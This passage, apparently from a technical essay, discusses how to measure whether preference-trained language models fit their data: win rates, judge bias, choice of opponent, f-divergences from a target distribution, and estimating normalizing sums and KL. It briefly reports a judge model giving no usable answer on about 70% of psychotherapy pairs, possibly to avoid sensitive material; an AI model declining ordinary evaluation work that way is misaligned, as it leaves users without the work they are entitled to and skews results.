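$$0.693 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

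The middle term rewards the policy for moving toward the preferred responses. The last term holds the policy back, and it acts like a KL penalty if the pairs come from the policy's current responses. But DPO's pairs are fixed in advance. As the policy moves away from the model that wrote them, the last term restrains it only on those old responses, and the policy can shift probability to responses that nobody has labeled. Nguyen and colleagues give more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce, and they report that this reduces over-optimization, particularly at low β.

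How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, let a 70-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people and label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimized responses against the smaller models. The gain in the large model's reward was roughly proportional to

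$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the reference model. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further gains nothing and risks over-optimization. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%.

### The judge's preferences and the data's

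A win rate measures fit only if the judge has the same preferences as the people or models who labeled the data. Zhang and Ranganath ensured this by relabeling their datasets, but most evaluations don't ensure it. When GPT-4 judges a model trained on human labels, the win rate depends both on what the model learned and on how far GPT-4 agrees with the labelers. Huo and colleagues' results suggest that this effect can be large, since the gains they measured with one reward model almost vanished when they used another.

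Random mistakes by the judge are fairly harmless. If a judge reversed 20% of its verdicts at random, always answering C would win 68.9% against the reference model instead of 81.5%, and the optimum at β = 1 would win 58.2% instead of 63.6%. Both figures move toward 50%, but their order stays the same. Systematic bias is worse because it can change the order. For example, a judge might favor responses from its own model family, so Li and colleagues used a Qwen model to compare two Gemma models. Human judges don't fully solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues call human win rate the gold standard, but note that it is expensive and depends on who the workers are.

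A judge may also fail to give a verdict. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), which uses preference pairs to steer a model without retraining it, the judge gave no usable answer on about 70% of the pairs in a psychotherapy dataset, possibly because it was avoiding sensitive material. The win rate for that dataset therefore covers only the remaining 30%, which may not be representative of the whole.

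The best-known bias is toward long responses. A common correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(b_0 + b_1 \times \text{difference in length})$$

Setting the length difference to zero leaves $\sigma(b_0)$, which estimates how often the model would win if both responses were equally long. In *Towards Spec Learning*, this adjustment changed win rates by at most six percentage points and never turned a win into a loss.

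Whether to correct for length depends on where the preference for long responses comes from. If only the judge has it, the correction removes an error. If the original labelers had it too, a model that learned to write long responses has followed its data, and the correction hides part of what it learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that controlling length during training doesn't prevent over-optimization, since models trained with a length penalty still deteriorated as they moved away from the reference model.

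### The choice of comparison model

Even with a perfect judge and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of opponent can change which policy looks better. For example, against an opponent that always answers A, a policy that always answers B wins 75% of the time, while a policy that answers A half the time and C half the time wins 70%. Against an opponent that always answers C, the first policy wins 25% and the second 30%. The log-odds form of win rate avoids this reversal. It scores the two policies equally against every opponent because their average rewards are the same.

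Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how the choice of opponent affects the ranking of 22 models, using the 750 prompts of the benchmark Arena-Hard v2.0. They had five judge models compare every pair of models, then checked how well the comparisons against a single opponent reproduced the full ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation with the full ranking ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 depending on the opponent. The correlation with rankings from human votes ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. Changing the opponent mattered about as much as changing the judge.

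The strongest and weakest models were the least useful opponents for comparing other models. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did little to distinguish the others. With o3 as the opponent, an evaluator would need about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice the size of the benchmark, to detect that one model beats another 55% of the time on the prompts that separate them. This alone is reason to place little confidence in small differences between published win rates.

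Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-strength opponent for leaderboards, but see no need for one when a study has a natural baseline. The reference model is the natural baseline for measuring fit. The policy should be compared with it directly, not through the two models' leaderboard ratings. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of the public voting site Chatbot Arena, finds that reported head-to-head comparisons between related versions of a model can be miscalibrated. The same problem may affect a policy and its reference model, since they are so closely related.

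### What the model could already do

A win rate against an outside opponent partly reflects abilities the model had before preference training. In the example, the reference model already wins 61.5% of the time against an opponent that always answers A. Using the reference model as the opponent removes this problem, because an unchanged model then scores exactly 50%. Imai and colleagues use this design to isolate the effect of preference training, and their baseline is a model fine-tuned on the same dataset.

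It doesn't make win rates comparable between models with different starting points. Suppose the reference model had given C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. Always answering C would win only 53.3%, and no policy could do better. A win rate of 53% would mean near-perfect learning for that model and very little for the original one, which could have reached 81.5%. Reporting the highest achievable win rate beside the actual one would help, but that maximum is hard to find outside a constructed example.

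A model can also lose abilities that win rate doesn't measure. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares DPO with its own method, MMPO, on Llama 3 8B. DPO's best win rate against the starting model was 64.5%, and MMPO's was 63.4%. But the DPO setting with that win rate averaged 1.5% lower than MMPO on LM Harness, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests.

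### Always giving the same answer

When preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, Zhang and Ranganath prove that the same policies maximize every form of win rate against every opponent. These are the policies that give only the highest-scoring responses. In the example, that means answering C every time, although a quarter of people prefer B to C.

The second condition of their theorem makes a result like this unavoidable. If a policy's score must be the average of its responses' scores, mixing in a less popular response can only lower it. A measure that satisfies the condition therefore cannot reward variety for its own sake or check that a model gives each response a particular share of the time. A divergence from a target distribution does check those shares, but it does not measure how well people like the responses.

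One reply is that a user who asks a question once has no reason to want anything but the most popular answer. This is persuasive for factual questions but much less so for requests for a poem or a baby name, because thousands of users would get the same response. A judge who sees one response at a time can't notice the repetition.

RLHF's KL penalty preserves some of the reference model's variety, so developers who use it don't maximize win rate alone. But the penalty is part of the training objective, and a reported win rate doesn't include it.

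Circular preferences change the result. Suppose again that people prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, each 75% of the time. Always answering B wins 75% of the time against an opponent that always answers A, but an opponent that could adapt would switch to C, and always answering B would then win only 25%. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins 50% against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more. Zhang and Ranganath discuss training methods in which the opponent is also trained to win. The resulting policy may vary its responses so that no opponent can beat it, and the proportions need not match how opinion is divided.

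## Distance from a target distribution of responses

A policy that always gives the most popular answer can have the highest win rate, even if its developers wanted more varied responses. An evaluator who has a particular mix of responses in mind can instead define a target distribution $p$, which specifies how often an ideal model would give each response. The evaluator then computes a divergence between $p$ and the trained policy $\pi$.

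Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) helped establish this view of preference training in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They observe that maximizing reward alone makes a language model collapse onto a narrow set of responses. Adding the KL penalty gives RLHF a definite target distribution, the regularized optimum.

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) separates the choice of target from the choice of divergence. A target can come from scores, as in RLHF, or from a filter that removes every response that breaks a rule. It can also come from a requirement on the whole distribution, for example that half of a model's biographies use mostly female pronouns. Scores for individual responses can't express this kind of requirement, because the proportion can only be measured across many biographies.

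### What each divergence punishes

The table compares five common divergences. In the Jensen-Shannon formula, $m$ is the average of the two distributions, $(p+\pi)/2$.

| Divergence | Formula | What it punishes most | When it is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $\sum_y p \log(p/\pi)$ | Rarely giving a response that the target gives often | The policy never gives a response that the target sometimes gives |
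| Reverse KL | $\sum_y \pi \log(\pi/p)$ | Often giving a response that the target gives rarely | The policy sometimes gives a response that the target never gives |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_y \lvert \pi - p\rvert$ | All misplaced probability equally | Never; the maximum is 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert m)$ | Large mismatches in either direction | Never; the maximum is log 2, or 0.69 |
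| Chi-square | $\sum_y (\pi-p)^2/p$ | The same as reverse KL, but more severely | The same as reverse KL |

All five are f-divergences, which have the form $\sum_y p(y)\,f\big(\pi(y)/p(y)\big)$ for some convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. If a model can match the target exactly, they all reach zero at the same policy, but they differ in how they rank policies that don't match the target.

Researchers often call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", because a policy can have a fairly low reverse KL while ignoring much of the target. Reverse KL still penalizes a policy for collapsing onto one response. A policy that always gives response $y$ has a reverse KL of $-\log p(y)$, which is small only if the target nearly always gives $y$ too. The dropped responses add nothing to the sum, but $y$ has more probability than the target gives it, and this raises the total. *TMPO* (2026),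 which presents a training method for diffusion models, overstates the problem when it describes reverse KL as letting a policy collapse onto one response without penalty.

KL values are hard to interpret on their own, but Pinsker's inequality converts them into a limit on the error in any response's probability. That probability can differ from the target by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the error to 10 percentage points. *TMPO* applies the inequality to forward KL, and it also holds for reverse KL.

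### The three-response example

Suppose the target is the regularized optimum at β = 1, which produces response A 25% of the time and responses B and C 37.5% of the time each. The table shows how far several policies are from this target. The halfway policy gives each response the average of its probabilities under the reference model and the target.

| Policy | Win rate against the reference model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-square |
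|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (optimum at β = 1) | 63.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway policy | 56.8% | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.175 | 0.020 | 0.177 |
| Reference model | 50% | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.350 | 0.082 | 0.707 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 74.7% | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.336 | 0.069 | 0.507 |
| Always C | 81.5% | infinite | 0.981 | 0.625 | 0.290 | 1.667 |

The policy that always answers C has the highest win rate but is the furthest from the target by every divergence. Its forward KL is infinite because it never answers A or B, which both have positive probability under the target. Its total variation of 0.625 means that 62.5% of its probability would have to move from C to other responses to match the target.

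A tiny change in behavior can make the forward KL finite. If the policy gave A and B once each in a thousand responses, its forward KL would fall to 3.24, while its reverse KL would barely change, from 0.98 to 0.97. Standard language models give every possible response some probability, so their forward KL is usually finite, though it may be very large. But for their win-rate tests, Haldar and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A model used this way gives one fixed response to each prompt, so its forward KL from any varied target is infinite, whatever its underlying probabilities.

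Divergences also detect a failure that ranking checks miss. The policy described earlier gives the fourth response, D, 90% of the time and divides the rest among A, B and C in the target's proportions. It ranks the responses in the labeled pairs exactly as the target does, because those pairs don't include D. If the target never gives D, the policy has a total variation of 0.9 and a forward KL of 2.30, and its reverse KL and chi-square are infinite.

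It is tempting to turn these numbers into a percentage by asking how much of the gap between the reference model and the target a policy has closed:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{policy, target})}{D(\text{reference model, target})}$$

The halfway policy closes 78% of the gap by forward KL, 75% by reverse KL and 50% by total variation. The first two figures are higher because KL behaves roughly like a squared distance near the target, so halving the distance cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The percentage of the gap closed is an illustration, not an established metric. It can also be negative, since a policy that always answers C is three times as far from the target by reverse KL as the reference model is.

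A perfect learner can also score badly if the evaluator picks the wrong β. The optimum at β = 0.5 reflects the same preferences as the target, learned without error. But measured by total variation, it closes only 4% of the gap between a model with no preference training and the target.

### Does the choice of divergence matter?

Go and colleagues tested this by training small models toward the same target with four objectives: forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon. They then measured each model's distance from the target with all four divergences. Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

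In one task, the target favored text with positive sentiment. The model trained on reverse KL had by far the lowest reverse KL, so an evaluator using only that measure would have picked it. But it was not the closest to the target by any of the other three measures, and its text was the most positive and the least varied.

This disagreement was unusual, since for most targets the same one or two models did best by every divergence. A divergence can also be a reasonable measure but a poor training objective. When the target required a particular word, such as "amazing", the model trained on forward KL did worse than the others even when measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that its training signal was too noisy.

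Reverse KL was infinite for every model in one version of the word task, because the target gave zero probability to any text without the required word and any ordinary language model will occasionally leave the word out. The researchers could therefore neither train on reverse KL nor report it.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines the same problem for tasks where an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. The natural target is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. As β approaches zero, the regularized optimum approaches this target in forward KL and total variation, but its reverse KL from the target is infinite at every β above zero. In an example with three correct answers out of five, the reverse KL is infinite at β = 0.05 even though the optimum gives a wrong answer only about twice in a billion tries.

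Two divergences can rank policies over the same five answers in opposite orders. One policy answers wrongly 7% of the time but otherwise keeps the target's proportions. Another answers wrongly only 2% of the time but gives the same correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 36% in the target. The first is closer to the filtered target by total variation (0.07 against 0.54), but the second has the lower reverse KL from the regularized optimum once β is small enough (at β = 0.05, 0.93 against 1.15 for the first). Dymetman argues that this is how training at low β can push a model toward a few correct answers when the model can't represent the target exactly.

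Whether that loss of variety matters depends on how people use the model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained models to write mathematical proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify. They used a family of divergences that runs from forward KL to reverse KL. Training near the reverse KL end gave the best chance of a correct proof on one attempt, while training near the forward KL end gave the best chance of at least one correct proof in 256 attempts. Closeness to the target in forward KL is therefore more useful to someone who can make many attempts.

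### The penalty changes the target

KL has two easily confused roles in preference training. It can measure how far a policy is from its target distribution, and it can serve as the penalty for moving away from the reference model, in which case it helps determine the target.

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended DPO from its usual reverse KL penalty to other penalties. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF with several penalties. Reverse KL gave the highest alignment accuracy (67.2%) and the least varied responses. Forward KL gave the lowest accuracy (54.3%) and the most varied responses, and a Jensen-Shannon penalty came close to reverse KL on both measures (66.8% accuracy).

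These results fit the idea that forward KL preserves variety, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) warns against applying that idea to penalties in general. The target depends jointly on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues find that both directions of KL tend to produce concentrated targets when the penalty is weak.

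In the three-response example, the forward KL penalty produces a more concentrated target than the reverse KL penalty, even though it is called mass-covering. With a forward KL penalty at β = 1, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting probabilities are 25% for A, 23% for B and 52% for C, compared with 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% under the reverse KL penalty. An evaluator who assumed the wrong penalty would find a total variation of 0.14 for a model that had learned its target perfectly.

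### Learning the target from preference pairs

All of these targets depend on the reference model or on a rule that someone chose. *Beyond RLHF*, which Yun, Kim and colleagues first posted in June 2025 as *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, takes a different approach. It supposes that an ideal language model exists and that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{p(y_1\mid x)^\gamma}{p(y_1\mid x)^\gamma + p(y_2\mid x)^\gamma}$$

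This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score defined as γ times the log of the ideal model's probability. At γ = 1, the example's target is the reference-free distribution described earlier: 7.7% for A, 23.1% for B and 69.2% for C.

The comparisons can't determine γ, so the developer still has to decide how sharp the target should be. At γ = 0.5, the same preferences would give a target of 1.1%, 9.9% and 89.0%. Yun and colleagues typically set γ between 0 and 1.

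In return for this assumption, they can prove that training reaches the target. They propose three methods. The first fits the policy's own probabilities to the pairs, much like DPO without the reference model. The second, preference distillation, trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's predicted percentages. The third is RLHF with an added reward for varied responses. For the first method, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

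$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $n$ is the number of preference pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among, and $C$ measures how well the data cover the target's responses. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The bound on forward KL scales as $1/n$, so doubling the data halves it. All three methods have a bound of this kind.

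The guarantee requires the target to be one of the candidate policies and the labels to follow the assumed formula. It also requires adequate coverage, measured by $C$, the smallest number for which every policy's squared reward error on the target's responses is at most $C$ times its squared error on the responses in the data. If people had compared only responses A and B, a policy could fit every comparison and still be badly wrong about response C. Then no finite $C$ would exist, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

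Even with good coverage, the hidden constant is very large and grows exponentially with $R$, a limit on how far the log-probabilities can vary. With $R = 1$, γ = 0.5, $C = 1$, 100 candidate policies and a 5% chance of failure, the bound given by the formula in the proof falls below 1 only with about 1.25 million pairs. Real language models have far wider ranges of log-probability. The theorem shows that the method works under its assumptions given enough pairs, but a developer can't use it to find out how close a particular model is to its target.

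Yun and colleagues also use their bounds to explain why RLHF often outperforms DPO. For their version of RLHF, $C$ depends only on the candidate reward models, which they expect to be simpler than the candidate language models. This explanation is plausible, but a smaller upper bound on one method's error doesn't prove that its actual error is smaller.

### Does RLHF have to underfit or collapse?

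*Beyond RLHF* also makes the more basic argument that the standard RLHF objective doesn't reach the ideal model, whether β stays fixed or shrinks toward zero. As the amount of preference data grows, a learner should rely more on the data and less on its starting point. If β stays fixed, the policy remains tied to the reference model however much data there is, which Yun and colleagues call underfitting. If β shrinks toward zero, the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring response.

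For the γ = 1 target from the example, if RLHF uses people's exact preferences, the forward KL from the target to the RLHF policy is 0.22 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it is 3.04, because the policy almost never gives A or B. The best choice, β = 0.53, reduces it to 0.003. The argument that RLHF misses the target at every β is therefore correct, but a well-chosen β can bring the policy very close, although finding that β would require knowing the target.

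Yun and colleagues tested the argument on an artificial problem with ten prompts and ten possible responses, using between 32 and 65,536 preference pairs. Because they had built the target, they could measure the forward KL directly. As the number of pairs grew, RLHF's forward KL eventually stopped falling, even though they chose the best β for each amount of data. With the added reward for variety, the forward KL kept approaching zero.

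A defender of RLHF could reply that its target is the regularized optimum, so a policy that reaches this optimum hasn't underfit. The developer may want the policy to stay close to the reference model, which learned grammar, facts and style from far more text than the preference data contain. Yun and colleagues consider it circular to justify an objective by showing that training reaches that objective's own solution. But their alternative rests on an assumption about what preferences reveal. Part of that assumption links the odds that people prefer one response over another to how often a model should give each response, and preference data can't test that part.

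The proofs leave out the KL penalty, but the practical methods used in the experiments with language models include it, so their target is again a mixture of the preferences and the reference model.

Those experiments report win rates and reward scores rather than the distance to the target, because nobody knows the ideal language model's probabilities. For example, on UltraFeedback, the first method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 29.6% to 53.2%, compared with 44.7% for DPO. This is good evidence that the method produces responses the judge prefers, but weak evidence that the model moved closer to the target, since a model that always gave the most popular answer would have a higher win rate than the target itself.

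### Distance from the starting model

For real models, researchers often report the KL divergence from the reference model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It measures how much training changed the policy, but not whether the change was in the right direction. In the example, the optimum at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.36 from the reference model. So does a policy that gives A 95.6% of the time, B 4.4% and never C. But the optimum wins 64% of its contests with the reference model, while the other policy wins only 40%.

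*Beyond RLHF* shows a similar pattern in real models. Yun and colleagues trained two Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. REBEL is an earlier method that trains a policy to match differences in a reward model's scores.

| Method | KL from start, 2.8B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL from start, 6.9B | Win rate, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
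| DPO | 64.4 | 47.3% | 54.5 | 55.6% |
| Their DPO-like method | 31.4 | 49.1% | 24.2 | 59.0% |
| REBEL | 25.7 | 71.0% | 29.8 | 82.5% |
| Preference distillation | 28.4 | 73.8% | 29.1 | 83.9% |
| RLHF | 24.9 | 72.0% | 24.4 | 82.0% |
| RLHF with a reward for variety | 25.9 | 73.0% | 24.1 | 84.0% |

On the smaller model, DPO moved the model more than twice as far as RLHF did and had a much lower win rate. On the larger one, RLHF and the DPO-like method moved the model almost the same distance, but their win rates were 23 percentage points apart. The methods also differed in their training data: DPO and the DPO-like method learned from labeled pairs, while the others also used a reward model to score new responses. The distance moved is therefore unlikely to have caused the difference in win rates.

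Distance from the start becomes more informative alongside the average reward. For two policies with the same regularized optimum $\pi^*$ as their target, the algebra behind that optimum gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi^*) = \big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - \frac{\bar r_1 - \bar r_2}{\beta}$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are the policies' average rewards. On the smaller model, RLHF had both a higher average reward than DPO (2.95 against 2.66) and a smaller divergence from the reference model. By this formula, it was closer than DPO to the optimum for that reward model at every value of β. The comparison favors RLHF, however, because RLHF trained on that reward model's scores and DPO did not.

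### Divergences and the win-rate theorem

Divergences fail the second condition of Zhang and Ranganath's win-rate theorem, which requires the score of a mixture of policies to be the average of their separate scores. For example, a policy that mixes "always A", "always B" and "always C" with weights of 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% matches the β = 1 target exactly, so its divergence is zero. But the three separate policies have reverse KL values of 1.39, 0.98 and 0.98, and total variation values of 0.75, 0.625 and 0.625.

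One argument for the condition is that each user normally sees a single response. A mixture of two policies serves some users exactly as one policy would and the rest as the other would, so nobody benefits from the mixing itself. Zhang and Ranganath also object to evaluations that rely on assumptions from outside the preference data. Every divergence relies on such assumptions, because someone has to supply the target distribution.

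Some goals, such as the balance of pronouns in the biographies, concern the whole distribution. A score that averages over individual responses can't express these goals or detect a loss of variety. Dymetman points out that when all correct answers earn the same reward, a policy that repeats one of them gets the same average reward as a policy that gives them all. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this loss of variety to this kind of averaging and argues that a KL penalty only pushes against it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that common outcomes earn less.

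The claim that nobody benefits from mixing is also false when a user draws many responses, as in the theorem-proving experiments. Ranganath also co-authored the paper on mode collapse, in which GX-Chen and colleagues train directly for diversity by replacing the usual target with one that has several peaks.

Divergences fail the averaging condition, but this therefore seems a weak objection to using them as measures of fit, since they still take account of how often the model gives each response. The objection about outside assumptions is harder to answer, and how serious it is depends on who is measuring. A developer checking a training run has already settled the form of the target by choosing β, the reference model and the penalty, but still has to estimate people's preferences. An outside evaluator may know none of these settings, and then couldn't distinguish a model that learned badly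 from one that learned a different target well.

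## Estimating a divergence in practice

An evaluator can calculate a divergence exactly for three responses, but has to estimate it from samples for a real model. Reverse KL from the regularized optimum is the easiest to estimate, because developers already track most of its terms during RLHF.

### Reverse KL as a shortfall

For any single response, the formula for the regularized optimum $\pi^*$ gives

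$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log Z(x)$$

Reverse KL is the average of the left side over the policy's own responses. Averaging the right side in the same way, and writing $\bar r$ for the policy's average reward, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\bar r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

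The bracket contains the RLHF objective, which an evaluator can estimate by sampling responses from the policy, scoring them with the reward model, and computing their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The only remaining term is $\log Z(x)$, which equals the maximum value of the objective divided by β. Reverse KL is therefore the amount by which the policy's objective, divided by β, falls short of that maximum.

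In the three-response example at β = 1, $Z$ is 2.4 and $\log Z$ is 0.875.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from the reference model | Objective | Shortfall from 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 1.24 | 0.36 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Always C | 2.20 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 0.98 |

The last column matches the reverse KL values calculated earlier from the full distributions.

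### Estimating the normalizing sum

$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. An evaluator can therefore estimate it by drawing $K$ responses from the reference model, scoring them, and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 24 responses per prompt to train models on mathematics problems. It samples at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, because truncation would add a further error.

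This estimate of $Z$ is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. The logarithm flattens as it rises, so overestimating $Z$ raises $\log Z$ by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the example, the estimate of $\log Z$ averages 0.55 with one sample, 0.67 with two and about 0.855 with 24, compared with the true value of 0.875. A low $\log Z$ makes the divergence look smaller, so the policy seems closer to the target than it is. With one sample per prompt, the untrained reference model would appear on average to match the target perfectly.

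Cheng and colleagues bound the error:

$$0 \;\le\; \log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat Z(x)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_x^2}{2K a_x^2}$$

Here $\hat Z$ is the estimate, $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and $a_x$ is a number that $e^{r/\beta}$ never falls below. Doubling the number of samples halves the bound. The error is the same for every policy scored with the same $\hat Z$, so it doesn't affect comparisons between policies that share a target.

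A more serious problem arises when rare responses have high rewards. At β = 0.5, the reference model gives C only 10% of the time, but C accounts for 71% of $Z$. A set of ten samples contains no C 35% of the time, and the estimate of $Z$ then averages 3.7 instead of 11.4. At β = 0.1, missing C lowers the estimate of $\log Z$ from 19.7 to about 10. A perfectly trained policy would then seem to have a divergence of about −10, although a divergence can't be negative.

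Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a usable estimate of $Z$ takes about $10^{40}$ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1. Most of $Z$ then comes from responses that score around ten standard deviations above average, which the reference model would almost never produce. Real rewards needn't follow a normal distribution that far out, but Matrenok and colleagues found that their own rewards did have a long upper tail.

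Rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong are easier to handle. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) studies this case and argues that the error is well controlled in realistic conditions. But Cheng and colleagues point out that its method estimates the normalizing term with β = 0.5 and trains the policy with β = 0.001. A training method can tolerate this mismatch, but an evaluator needs the target's own $Z$. Hard prompts are also a problem. If the reference model answers correctly 1% of the time, 24 samples will contain no correct answer 79% of the time. In those cases, at β = 0.1, the estimate of $\log Z$ is 0, while the true value is 5.4.

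There are several ways around the difficulty:

- **Change the reward.** Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile, meaning the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. When rewards vary continuously, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $Z$ is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. The cost is a different target. In the example, the quantiles of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and the optimum at β = 1 would give C 13% of the time instead of 37.5%. This makes sense for a model trained on quantile rewards, but for any other model it measures distance from the wrong distribution.

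- **Bracket the answer.** *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes how to get an upper bound on $\log Z$ as well as a lower one, provided some samples from the target are available. In a simple version for the example, the bounds average 0.55 and 1.24 with one sample, and 0.67 and 1.09 with two. A wide gap warns the evaluator that the estimate is poor. Exact samples from the target are hard to get for a real model, though.

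- **Use the policy's own responses.** *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) estimates $Z$ from responses that the policy generates during training, and weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the reference model to its probability under the policy. As a way of measuring fit, this can fail badly. A policy that always answers C never reveals the rewards of A and B. Its estimate of $\log Z$ is −0.11, exactly equal to its own objective, so its estimated divergence is zero.

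### Whose preferences the number reflects

Even with an exact value of $\log Z$, the divergence measures distance from the reward model's optimum, not from the optimum for the people whose choices trained it. Suppose a reward model learned that people prefer B to A by 3 to 1, but mistakenly scored C the same as B. Its optimum at β = 1 gives A 33% of the time, B 50% and C 17%. A policy that matched it would have a measured divergence of zero, but its reverse KL from the optimum for people's real preferences would be 0.10.

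Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that theoretical work on choosing among a model's responses usually takes the reward model's error as given instead of analyzing how well the reward can be learned. A common measure of this error is the average squared difference between learned and true rewards over the reference model's responses. That average gives C a weight of only 10%, although the optimum at β = 1 produces C 37.5% of the time. A reward model can therefore have a low average error and still be wrong about the responses that training will make common.

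DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, and the policy's implicit reward can't be used instead, because the policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward. The formula would give a divergence of exactly zero however little the policy had learned. To evaluate a DPO model, an evaluator has to train a reward model or find an existing one, and the result depends on how well that model represents the preference data.

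### Sampling the KL from the reference model

The policy's KL divergence from the reference model also needs care. Let $u$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled response divided by the policy's. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares three common estimators, k1, k2 and k3. The table applies them to the optimum at β = 1, whose true KL divergence is 0.36.

| Estimator | Formula | If the sample is A | If it is B | If it is C | Average | Standard deviation |
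|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log u$ | −0.88 | 0.22 | 1.32 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$ | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| k3 | $u-1-\log u$ | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The k1 estimator is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative. The k2 estimator is never negative but has the wrong average. In this example k3 looks best because it is right on average, is never negative and varies least.

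The k3 estimator can do much worse when the policy almost never gives a response that the reference model often gives. For example, a policy that answers C 99.8% of the time, and A and B 0.1% each, has a KL divergence of 2.28 from the reference model. Every sample of C gives a k3 value of 1.40, and the rest of the average comes from the rare samples of A and B, whose k3 values are 593 and 293. An evaluator who draws 100 responses has an 82% chance of seeing only C and reporting 1.40.

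In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found the same kind of failure in a real model. They used DPO to train GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, then generated 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The table shows the average estimate and its standard deviation across repeated samples.

| Estimator | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
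|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
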